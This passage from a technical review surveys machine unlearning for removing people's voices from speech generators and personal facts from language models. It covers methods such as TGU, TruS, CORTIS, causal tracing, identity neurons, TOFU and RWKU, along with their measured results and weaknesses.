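TGU reduced the similarity between generated speech and the forgotten speakers' samples to the range for different people, with little harm to other voices. On a scale from 1 to 5, human listeners rated this similarity at 4.44 for the original model and 1.28 after TGU. The result was about the same whether the researchers removed one, three or ten people. TGU also worked for a voice absent from the original training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

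### Why two standard methods broke the speech

Gradient reversal trains the model to raise its loss on recordings of the person being removed, whereas ordinary training would lower it. The divergence method trains the new model to differ as much as possible from the original on those recordings, while staying close to it on everyone else's.

Neither method specifies what the model should produce instead of the forgotten voice. The VoiceBox loss measures errors in the whole sound, including the words, so noise raises it just as a different voice does. The error also has no upper limit, so training can keep making the output worse. After the divergence method, nearly half the words in the forgotten speakers' output were wrong. Its similarity score of 0.179 looks like a success only because noise does not sound like anybody. TGU avoids this failure because it trains the model to produce intelligible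 speech.

Speech recognisers fail in a similar way. When Ok and colleagues applied gradient reversal to a speech recogniser, word errors for the five forgotten people rose from 8.9% to 99.6%, and an attacker became slightly better at detecting that these people had been in the training data. Ok and colleagues' own method pushes the forgotten speakers' embeddings away from their original positions while training the recogniser on everyone else's speech. It kept word errors at 9.6% and reduced the attacker's success to 52.6%, almost the same as the 52.7% for the retrained recogniser.

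### Measuring randomness

A low similarity score does not show whether the replacement voice is random. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a score called *speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting* (spk-ZRF). For each test sample, the unlearned model speaks the text with the sample as input, and the original model speaks it without one. A recognition network turns both results into speaker embeddings, which a standard function converts into lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The score is

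$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{JSD}(p_i, q_i),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical lists and grows as they differ. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the unlearned model's voices are as random as those the original produces without a sample.

The score for forgotten speakers was 0.846 for the original model, 0.871 after TGU and 0.810 after the divergence method. The divergence method's failure was therefore visible in this score, though not in similarity alone. But the score's range is narrow, since even a model that imitates its sample faithfully scores 0.846.

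The formula is also flawed because it compares each output with one random voice and never compares the outputs with one another. Suppose voices lie on a line, random voices are equally likely to be at −1 or 1, and squared distance stands in for the divergence. A model that picks its voice at random has an average squared distance of 2 from the comparison voice, because the squared distance is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. A model that always uses the same voice at 0 has a squared distance of 1 every time, so it scores better even though its voice never varies. A plot of the embeddings is better evidence that TGU's voices vary. It showed outputs for different forgotten speakers mixed together, with no separate cluster for each person.

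### Steering the generator at the time of use

TGU requires more training for every new request. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged. Its system, TruS, keeps a pool of speaker embeddings from people who have opted out. When a user submits a sample of one of these people's voices, TruS edits the generator's representations while it produces the speech. The generator is F5-TTS, a more recent model than VoiceBox.

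TruS first runs samples from 30 other people through F5-TTS and averages their representations at every layer and generation step. Call this average $P$. If $X$ is the representation for the person who opted out, the direction that distinguishes her from the average is

$$S = \frac{X - P}{\lVert X - P\rVert},$$

and TruS replaces $X$ with

$$X' = X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this would be an ordinary linear deletion of the direction $S$. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.2, which overshoots zero, so a component of 5 along $S$ becomes −1.

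TruS edits only some layers and generation steps. For each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between $X$ and $P$, averaged over the generation steps, and skips layers whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. In the remaining layers, it edits only the steps where the similarity is below that layer's average.

In tests on ten people from the training data of F5-TTS, TruS reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477, and word errors stayed at about 3%. For ten people from outside the training data, it reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, but word errors rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. Both reductions in similarity are just over a quarter. SGU reduced similarity much further for the first group, to 0.106, but it also reduced similarity for other people from 0.678 to 0.290.

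A single sample differs from the average in its words and emotion as well as its voice, so the direction $S$ may contain some of each. Lee and colleagues tested this on recordings of actors expressing emotions, and emotional similarity hardly changed, from 0.732 to 0.723. But F5-TTS barely imitated these actors even before steering, when voice similarity was 0.217, compared with 0.131 after. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether TruS preserves emotion when it suppresses a close imitation.

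For people who have not opted out, the paper repeats the original model's scores because TruS doesn't change their samples. This assumes that the system always recognises who has opted out. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scores can depend on this assumption. The researchers put a filter in front of another generator, StyleTTS2. If a sample was too similar to any recording of a forgotten speaker, the filter replaced it with one from someone else. At the recognition network's default threshold, the filter replaced so many samples that similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The forgotten speaker also scored 0.63, so this is roughly the network's score for unrelated voices. When the researchers told the filter who was speaking, similarity stayed at 0.87 for everyone else and 0.63 for the forgotten speaker.

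### TGU on other generators

TGU has worked much less well outside VoiceBox. When Lee and colleagues applied it to F5-TTS, speaker similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510 for forgotten speakers, and it also fell from 0.678 to 0.549 for other people. Training took 430 hours on two GPUs.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted TGU to StyleTTS2, using the voices of other speakers as targets. For one person from the training data, the similarity between generated speech and that person's voice fell from 0.88 to 0.77, less than halfway to the level for unrelated voices. When the model had to forget 100 people, similarity was 0.78 for them and 0.79 for everyone else, so the model had only become worse at imitating people in general. A version that also penalised resemblance to forgotten speakers lowered similarity to 0.48 for one person, but word errors on that person's samples rose from 2.7% to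 7.9%. The researchers retrained only one component of StyleTTS2, which may partly explain the weak results.

They also checked whether the replacement voices resembled other people on the forget list. With 15 people on the list, the closest match averaged 0.91, which they interpret as unresolved leakage. But the filter with perfect knowledge, which used only voices from outside the list, also scored 0.91. With enough people to compare, almost any voice may resemble one of them on this measure.

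### Forgetting or a learned exception

After TGU, VoiceBox no longer imitated the ten speakers well, at least when users submitted an ordinary sample, which is the result a person worried about impersonation would want. But the model has probably learned to treat their voices as exceptions rather than forgotten them. A model retrained without the ten speakers' recordings still imitated them well, while the TGU model, which had extra training on those recordings, did not. To ignore these ten people's samples while following everyone else's, the TGU model has to tell them apart, so its weights must contain some information about their voices.

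One could reply that she asked for the imitation to stop and that the method hardly matters. An exception in the weights also has an advantage over TruS or a filter, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. But a user could find out who has opted out by uploading recordings of various people and noting which ones produce speech in a different voice.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, found strong evidence that the ability to imitate a person survives that person's removal. They used TGU to remove people from VoiceBox one after another, without keeping the earlier people's recordings. The similarity between the generated voice and the first person's voice fell from 0.721 to 0.164, then rose to 0.612 after a second person was removed. This reversed about 80% of the drop without any further use of the first person's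 data. Training for the second removal includes practice at imitating everyone else, and nothing in it stops the model from imitating the first person again. A provider could include the first person's recordings in every later round of training, but it would have to keep the data she wanted deleted.

For each new removal request, the CORTIS method trains only the 30% of weights that matter most for that request relative to earlier requests and to ordinary imitation. It also stores the main directions in which earlier removals changed the weights and deletes those directions from each new change, just as linear erasure deletes speaker directions from a representation.

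After five removals, all five people had similarity scores below 0.18, while the score for others had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527. Without the second restriction, the scores for the first two people had risen back to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request. CORTIS deletes the recordings but keeps these directions and a record of which weights mattered for each person, so the provider still holds information derived from each person's voice data.

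### Tests of recovery, similar voices and altered samples

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could restore the forgotten voices by training the TGU model only on recordings of the ten forgotten people. With 15 minutes of speech per person, similarity rose from 0.169 to 0.735, higher than in the original model. With one minute per person, it barely changed, at 0.162. In both cases the model became much worse at imitating other people, with a similarity of 0.303 after the 15-minute training and 0.226 after the one-minute training. They conclude that the original model cannot be restored, and that an attacker with 15 minutes of speech could build a similar imitation from an ordinary speech generator.

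But an attacker who wants one person's voice does not need to restore the original model. The experiment also did not compare the TGU model with one that had never learned these voices, so it cannot show whether the TGU model relearned them unusually fast. The failure with one minute of audio is less reassuring because, in the 2026 study, training on other people brought a forgotten voice back. Someone with the weights could try this deliberately. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not study such attacks, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave deliberate recovery to future work. Lee and colleagues report no recovery test for TruS.

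The 2025 study also examined people who sound similar to a forgotten speaker. For samples from other people that scored above 0.40 for similarity to at least one recording of a forgotten speaker, TGU lowered the similarity of the imitation only from 0.637 to 0.622, while SGU lowered it to 0.411. TGU's exception is therefore fairly narrow and spares most people with similar voices. But 0.40 is well below the 0.66 average for two recordings of the same person, so the test provides little evidence about siblings or skilled impressionists. The TruS paper has no comparable test.

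Neither paper tests altered samples. A user could raise the pitch of a forgotten person's recording until the model no longer treats it as hers, have the model imitate the altered voice, and then lower the pitch of the output. The closest experiment in the 2025 study changed a generation setting that controls how strongly the model follows its inputs. Turning it off raised the output's similarity to the forgotten speakers from 0.169 to 0.265, still well below a convincing imitation. Training the model to ignore altered versions of her voice might block the pitch trick, but it would also widen the exception and could affect more people who merely sound like her.

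## Where a language model keeps what it knows about a person

A user only has to type a name to get facts about a person from a language model, whereas cloning a voice requires a recording. The question "Where was Barack Obama born?" doesn't mention Hawaii, so the model has to get that from its weights. Researchers have traced how language models process names to see where they retrieve such facts. They have also tested whether knowing the location makes the facts easier to remove, but those results conflict.

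### From a name to a fact

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a representation of each token at every layer. A layer has two main parts. The *attention* part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the *feed-forward* part works on each token separately. Both add their results to the existing representation. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the representation of token $t$ after layer $l$, then

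$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward part.

The feed-forward part contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron compares the incoming representation with a fixed pattern, which gives a number $c_i$ for how strongly it responds. It then adds that multiple of a fixed vector $v_i$:

$$m = \sum_i c_i v_i.$$

The patterns and vectors are weights, so many researchers regard the feed-forward part as a lookup table in which each pattern is a key and each vector is the stored value.

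A language model retrieves a fact about a person in several steps. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied how a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. In their account, early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, since "Michael" alone could refer to many people. Feed-forward layers then add stored facts about the athlete, including the sport, to that token's representation. In later layers, attention copies the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account.

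Guo and colleagues looked for the middle step in three newer models by training probes to predict the sport from the representation at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply over a few layers, which they took to be where the model looks up the fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar sequence in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs.

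### Causal tracing

A probe shows only that information is present. *Causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the answer depends on it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. The experimenter then adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.1%. Finally, the experimenter runs the noisy prompt again but copies in one representation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that representation carried what the answer needed. The fraction of the loss that it recovers is

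$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the copied representation raised the probability to 46.2%, the effect would be 0.5. In practice, researchers copy several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, so they locate a region of the network rather than a single layer.

Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, traced facts about 100 well-known people. They found strong effects at the last token of the person's name in the middle layers, where the feed-forward parts contributed most, and at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, where attention was important. Disabling the feed-forward parts reduced the effect of the restored representations much more than disabling attention did. This fits the account in which feed-forward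 layers look up facts at the name and attention carries them to the end of the prompt. However, the researchers write in the text that feed-forward parts outweigh attention most at the end of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure caption.

Han and colleagues also found that editing the model at the last token of the person's name removed slightly more information about them, and did slightly less harm to related facts, than editing it at the end of the prompt.

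Averages over 100 people show where a model retrieves information about people in general, but they cannot show whether it stores information about Jackie Chan in a different place from information about Bruce Lee.

### Neurons for individual people

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains "grandmother cells", single cells that each respond to one person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the equivalent in language models. They took 200 popular subjects, including people, places and films, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron that represents Trump's identity should respond strongly to his name whichever attribute the prompt mentions.

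The researchers recorded how strongly every neuron responded at the last token of the name. Some neurons respond strongly to everything, so they first measured each neuron's average response $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 unrelated prompts. They then rescaled its response $c$ to each prompt about the subject and ranked the neurons by strength and consistency:

$$z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

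A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron that scores 9 on one prompt and 11 on another has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so $S = 100$. One that scores 5 and 15 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, so $S = 20$. The neuron with the highest $S$ becomes the candidate for that subject.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two prompts per subject, which can make individual results unstable. Their main model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, has about 530,000 neurons, so some will respond nearly equally to both prompts by chance and receive an inflated score. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence, and the case for these neurons depends on what happened when the researchers altered them.

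#### Why the early layers

For 99% of the subjects, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert the various ways of writing a name into one identity, which later layers use to find facts. They point out that the ranking covered all layers, so the top neurons could have been in later ones.

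The score itself may still have been biased toward early layers. It is higher for neurons whose activation changes little with the rest of the prompt, and in the first layers there have been few attention steps to mix words like "origin" or "role" into the name's representation. A later neuron could be just as specific to Trump but score lower because its activation varies with the question.

#### The Obama neuron

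The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. Researchers suppressed it by multiplying its response by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The model continued to write fluently.

A factor of zero would switch the neuron off, but a factor of −3 makes it subtract three times what it normally adds. This could push the representation away from Obama even if other neurons also identify him. The experiment therefore shows that this neuron strongly and specifically influences what the model recalls about Obama, but not that deleting it would have the same effect.

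On the same task, 131 of the 200 neurons passed automatic checks of whether the neuron was in an early layer, whether suppressing it impaired recall of its own subject, and whether the model still worked normally. The other 69 failed, and the paper does not break down the failures by cause. A subject whose neuron failed may depend on several neurons together, which a search for single neurons can miss.

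Only 26 of the 48 neurons for people passed (54%), compared with 56 of 82 for places (68%) and 49 of 70 for everything else (70%). Those that failed include the neurons for George Washington, Mark Twain, Johann Sebastian Bach and Muhammad Ali. The 26 that passed include some for gods, such as Thor and Krishna, which were counted as people.

In the published list of neurons, Helen of Troy and the city of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured responses at the last token, so some neurons may respond to a word more than to an identity. Suppressing the neuron for Helen could then damage the model's knowledge of Troy.

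#### Activating a neuron without the name

In a second test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They gave X the average representation of all the subjects and set the chosen neuron to the value it has for one of them. They used only the 109 questions the model could answer when given the name, and counted a success if the start of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Activating the right neuron succeeded for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for activating another subject's neuron and 1.8% for activating none.

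The researchers tried several strengths for each subject, up to 200 times the normal shift, and reported the best result, which they concede may be optimistic. The large gap between the right and wrong neurons is still good evidence that the right ones help identify particular subjects.

#### Other spellings, other models and people who are not famous

If a neuron represents an identity, it should respond to every form of the name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. The acronym and full name of the FBI also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. These are three favourable examples from one model, and the evidence from other model families is weaker.

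The study covered seven models. Additional training to follow instructions changed little: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same top neuron as the original model for 190 of the 200 subjects, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B also had candidates in early layers, but suppressing them had less clear-cut effects. The results for Qwen2.5-7B and the four models from other families were:

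| Model | Passed suppression test | Of those, also passed activation test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 of 200 | 75 of 131 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 of 200 | 23 of 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 200 | 5 of 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 of 200 | 5 of 40 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 of 200 | 12 of 33 |

In the four other families, the candidate neurons were spread more widely and lay deeper in the network. When the form of a name changed, the top neuron stayed the same only 30% to 50% of the time. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall of the comparison subject. As far as this method can detect, single neurons for famous people therefore seem common in Qwen2.5 and much rarer in the other families.

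Yona and colleagues tested 200 people, all chosen for their popularity. Someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, about whom ChatGPT invented a murder story, appears in far fewer documents. A model might have no neuron for such a person and identify him through a combination of neurons that also respond to other names. The lack of tests on less famous people is a serious gap because private individuals are the most likely to want removal.

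### An access point is different from a store

The Obama neuron seems to work like an entry in a library catalogue. It adds a vector that identifies Obama as the subject of the question, and later layers use that vector to retrieve his wife's name or his birthplace. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the neurons as access points to facts spread through the network. If they are right, disabling the Obama neuron would leave the facts in place, and anyone who found another way to activate the same later layers could retrieve them.

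Questions that leave out a person's name may still draw out what a model knows about them after an edit meant to remove it. Han and colleagues edit the model at the last token of the name. Their edit lowered Llama 3's score on simple questions about the removed people from 72 to 9 out of 100. On reversed questions, which describe a person and ask for the name, the score fell only from 88 to 30, so the edit was less effective at stopping the model from recalling a name from a description.

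The evidence for a separate store is less direct than the evidence for the access point. Activating the neuron restores answers that the prompt does not contain, so the neuron must lead to them, but this does not show which weights hold each answer. The neuron's own vector could also contain some of the facts.

### Features that signal a known name

A model can also represent whether it knows a name at all. To find such signals, Ferrando and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a representation $x$ as a sum of directions from a long list:

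$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j.$$

Training keeps most of the numbers $f_j$ at zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers call these directions *features* because many correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active for one group than the other. A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. The highest-scoring features in Gemma 2 2B were in the middle layers, from about layer 9, and distinguished known from unknown names for players, films, cities and songs. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

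These features affect what the model does. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature to Gemma 2 2B's representations and asked it 100 questions about unknown names, it refused to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write this feature, refusals fell sharply. When they added the "known" feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the representations, so these were strong interventions. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

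The "unknown" feature also reduces later layers' attention to the name. The model may therefore fail to retrieve a fact that earlier layers have looked up, because the last step of retrieval does not happen.

According to Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work, which followed how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, confirmed that features for known names suppress refusals. In his own experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found a direction that separates refusals from confident wrong answers. Pushing the representation along it made every response begin with a refusal phrase, but only about a third ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer the question. Forcing the opening words without changing the representation produced the same refusal rate.

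Pushing the other way along the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how an answer begins, not the knowledge behind it. His results may not apply directly to unfamiliar people, because all 147 of the model's original refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events named a year. Still, a developer who made a model treat a person's name as unknown could get convincing refusals while all the facts remained in the weights.

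### Editing where tracing points

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in another city. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and then how successfully ROME could change the answer there. Their score for success was the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

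$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}.$$

Tracing did not reliably show where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, facts with a stronger tracing effect tended to be slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13 with editing success), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

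The edits' average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The main lesson for removal is therefore that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact. Each layer adds to the same running representation, so a change in one layer can outweigh what other layers retrieve. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy prompt, which closely imitates tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

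Guo and colleagues' explanation is that tracing may favour the later steps that extract an answer, which many facts share, because it measures effects on the output. They instead edited only the feed-forward layers that look facts up, changing the sport that the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions and, separately, retrained it on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back.

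Edits to the lookup layers held up better in both tests than edits to components chosen by tracing or to the whole model. Correctly understanding how the model retrieves facts therefore seems to help make edits last. But the model uses these layers for all athletes, so the result does not depend on finding a separate place for each one.

### Removing facts from known weights

Localized removal can fail because it targeted the wrong part of the model or because location does not matter. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have trained models in which they control where facts are stored.

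Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used questions and answers about invented authors. They first trained a model on the authors it was supposed to keep, which gave them a reference that had never learned the others. They then picked 10% of the feed-forward vectors $v_i$ at random and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten, so anything the model learned about these authors had to be in the chosen vectors. They tried to remove the authors by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

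Unlearning worked no better when it targeted the correct vectors than when it targeted random ones. Lee and colleagues compared four unlearning methods on two models, measuring how much each model forgot and how much it retained as unlearning progressed. They found no statistically significant differences between the correct and random vectors. With one widely used method on Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the random ones. They also trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce the reference model's outputs directly, and this worked about as well with the wrong vectors.

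The researchers conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for effective unlearning. The evidence for this is strong if unlearning is judged by the model's outputs. But when they changed only the random vectors, the vectors that stored information about the authors to be forgotten stayed unchanged. The model stopped giving the answers because other weights now counteracted the stored ones. The information was therefore suppressed in that case, and the main comparison does not test how easily someone could reverse the suppression.

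#### What LACUNA measured

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, included such a test. They started from two open models with 1 and 7 billion weights and continued training them on ordinary text mixed with articles, posts and questions about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. For text about a person in group $g$, training changed each weight $\theta_i$ by

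$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i^{(g)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 for the group's own weights and 0 for all others. Ordinary text could change every weight. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the researchers knew which weights had learned the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers to be removed.

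They then applied three existing unlearning methods and scored each weight by how much, or in which direction, it had changed. They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a method that was given the storage weights. OracleGrad's precision was 0.915, as expected, because it could change only those weights.

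To test whether the addresses could return, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose details the models had memorised. They then questioned the models about 100 people from the forget set, with 200 attempts. Many addresses returned after the two methods that choose particular components to edit, some returned after SimNPO, and OracleGrad leaked the least.

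This supports the idea that removing information from the weights that store it makes recovery harder. But OracleGrad also used a different unlearning objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. Phone and driver's licence numbers were as hard to recover after SimNPO as after OracleGrad, despite SimNPO's poor precision. A better test would be to apply one objective to the correct weights and to an equal number of wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to recover the facts.

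#### Choosing weights by the effect of changing them

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should choose which weights to update based on what the update would do. The researchers put invented facts into known parts of Qwen2.5-7B and built a detector that identified the part holding each fact almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They then compared unlearning in the model's original weights with unlearning in a small set of added weights. Unlearning worked better in the part that stored the fact for only 17 of 36 facts.

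Although that figure is close to chance, the added weights won for 35 of the 36 facts, which left little variation for the place of storage to predict. The experiment therefore shows that the type of weights can matter more than where a fact is stored, but it gives less evidence about how to choose among weights of the same type.

To choose which weights to update, Qian and colleagues estimate how much a small update to each group of weights would help forgetting, and subtract the damage it would do to other knowledge. The best groups depended on the unlearning method. For two closely related methods, only about 14% of the groups chosen for either one were chosen for both. On questions about invented authors, their approach clearly beat several other ways of choosing weights, but its lead over random selection was tiny (0.005 and 0.007, compared with 0.136 and 0.298 over one established method).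 Random selection had also performed well for Lee and colleagues. On the LACUNA models, the approach did best on average with two unlearning methods, but several rivals did better with a third, mainly because of the questions about birth cities. These scores combine forgetting with damage to other knowledge, and do not measure whether the facts can return.

Both LACUNA and the experiment by Lee and colleagues also depend on an artificial arrangement. In ordinary training, every document can change every weight, so facts about one person may be spread among weights that are also used for thousands of other people. Boglioni and colleagues accept that precise localization may be unrealistic in that case. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorises to designated weights during training, so that developers know where to find it if someone later asks for its removal.

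## Removing what a language model knows about a person

Confining private facts to designated weights helps only if the developer plans for it before training. With an ordinary model, the developer has to remove a person without knowing which weights encode information about them, and often without knowing what the model has learned. A request to delete a leaked address specifies what to remove, but someone who wants to be removed entirely can usually give only a name.

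### Facts that nobody has listed

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the forget set from the *target set*, which contains everything the model knows about the person. Removal has to work on the target set, but nobody can write that set down for a real person, so Ma and colleagues tried to get it from the model. They prompted the model to write questions containing the person's name, answer them and judge each answer several times, and they kept only the question-answer pairs that it accepted every time.

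Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Anchors to Supervision* that asking the person for a list of facts to remove would give the company even more private information. They add that the company would struggle to check whether the list contained facts about somebody else, or text designed to damage the model. Their system, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description of the person. It asks the model about the person many times, keeps whatever recurs in enough of the answers, and then asks how each of these items relates to the person. It uses the resulting associations to write questions that the model should no longer be able to answer, and questions about related people that it should still be able to answer.

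Many facts also belong to more than one person. A marriage is part of two biographies, and a film's cast list is part of dozens. If a wife asks for removal, whoever compiles the forget and retain sets for unlearning has to decide whether the model may still name her when a user asks about her husband.

### Invented authors and real celebrities

Researchers rely mainly on two benchmarks. One of them, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), solves the problem of the unknown target set by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors takes little compute and provides a retrained reference model.

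TOFU's main score compares the unlearned model with this reference. For each question about a removed author, the *truth ratio* compares the probability of a correct answer with the probabilities of several wrong ones. Let $F_u(x)$ and $F_r(x)$ be the shares of questions on which the unlearned model and the reference model have a truth ratio of at most $x$. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between them,

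$$D = \max_x \lvert F_u(x) - F_r(x)\rvert,$$

and *forget quality* is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. A second score, *model utility*, combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It is a harmonic mean, so it drops to zero if any of the nine does.

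Forget quality depends on the number of questions. With the 20 questions about one author, the p-value falls below 5% only when the gap reaches roughly 43 percentage points. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, roughly 10 points are enough. So a forget quality of 0.5 is much weaker evidence of forgetting for one author than for 20.

RWKU tests unlearning on 200 real, famous people about whom models already learned facts in ordinary training. Its forget questions include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial prompts designed to get around a refusal. Other questions cover *neighbours*, closely related facts that the model should retain. Nobody can remove every text that mentions Taylor Swift and retrain the model, so RWKU has no reference model. It can show that a model gives fewer correct answers about her after unlearning, but not how many a model never trained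 on text about her would get right.

The design that makes TOFU precise may also keep its results from carrying over to real people. Ma and colleagues found that information about people was easier to remove when a model had learned it in fine-tuning rather than in its original training.

### Making the right answer less likely

Ordinary training raises the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the right answer $y$ to a question $x$. *Gradient ascent* reverses this on the forget set, just as gradient reversal did with speech:

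$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As with speech, nothing stops the training from making the output ever worse. Qiu and colleagues point out another source of damage. A substantial share of the words in a forget set typically has nothing to do with the person, and gradient ascent makes those less likely too.

When Ma and colleagues removed single TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent cut the average probability of the right answers from 0.99 to 0.0009 and lowered model utility from 0.63 to 0.57. Removing 20 authors did far more damage, cutting utility from 0.62 to zero in the baseline figures in Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. Forget quality was also practically zero, because the broken model did not resemble one that had never been trained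 on those authors.

A common remedy, *gradient difference*, adds ordinary training on the retain set. This helps, but *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) still found a significant drop in utility on TOFU. Replacing gradient ascent with a different loss function prevented most of that drop.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the push weaker as the answer becomes less likely. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer, $y^+$, to another, $y^-$:

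$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

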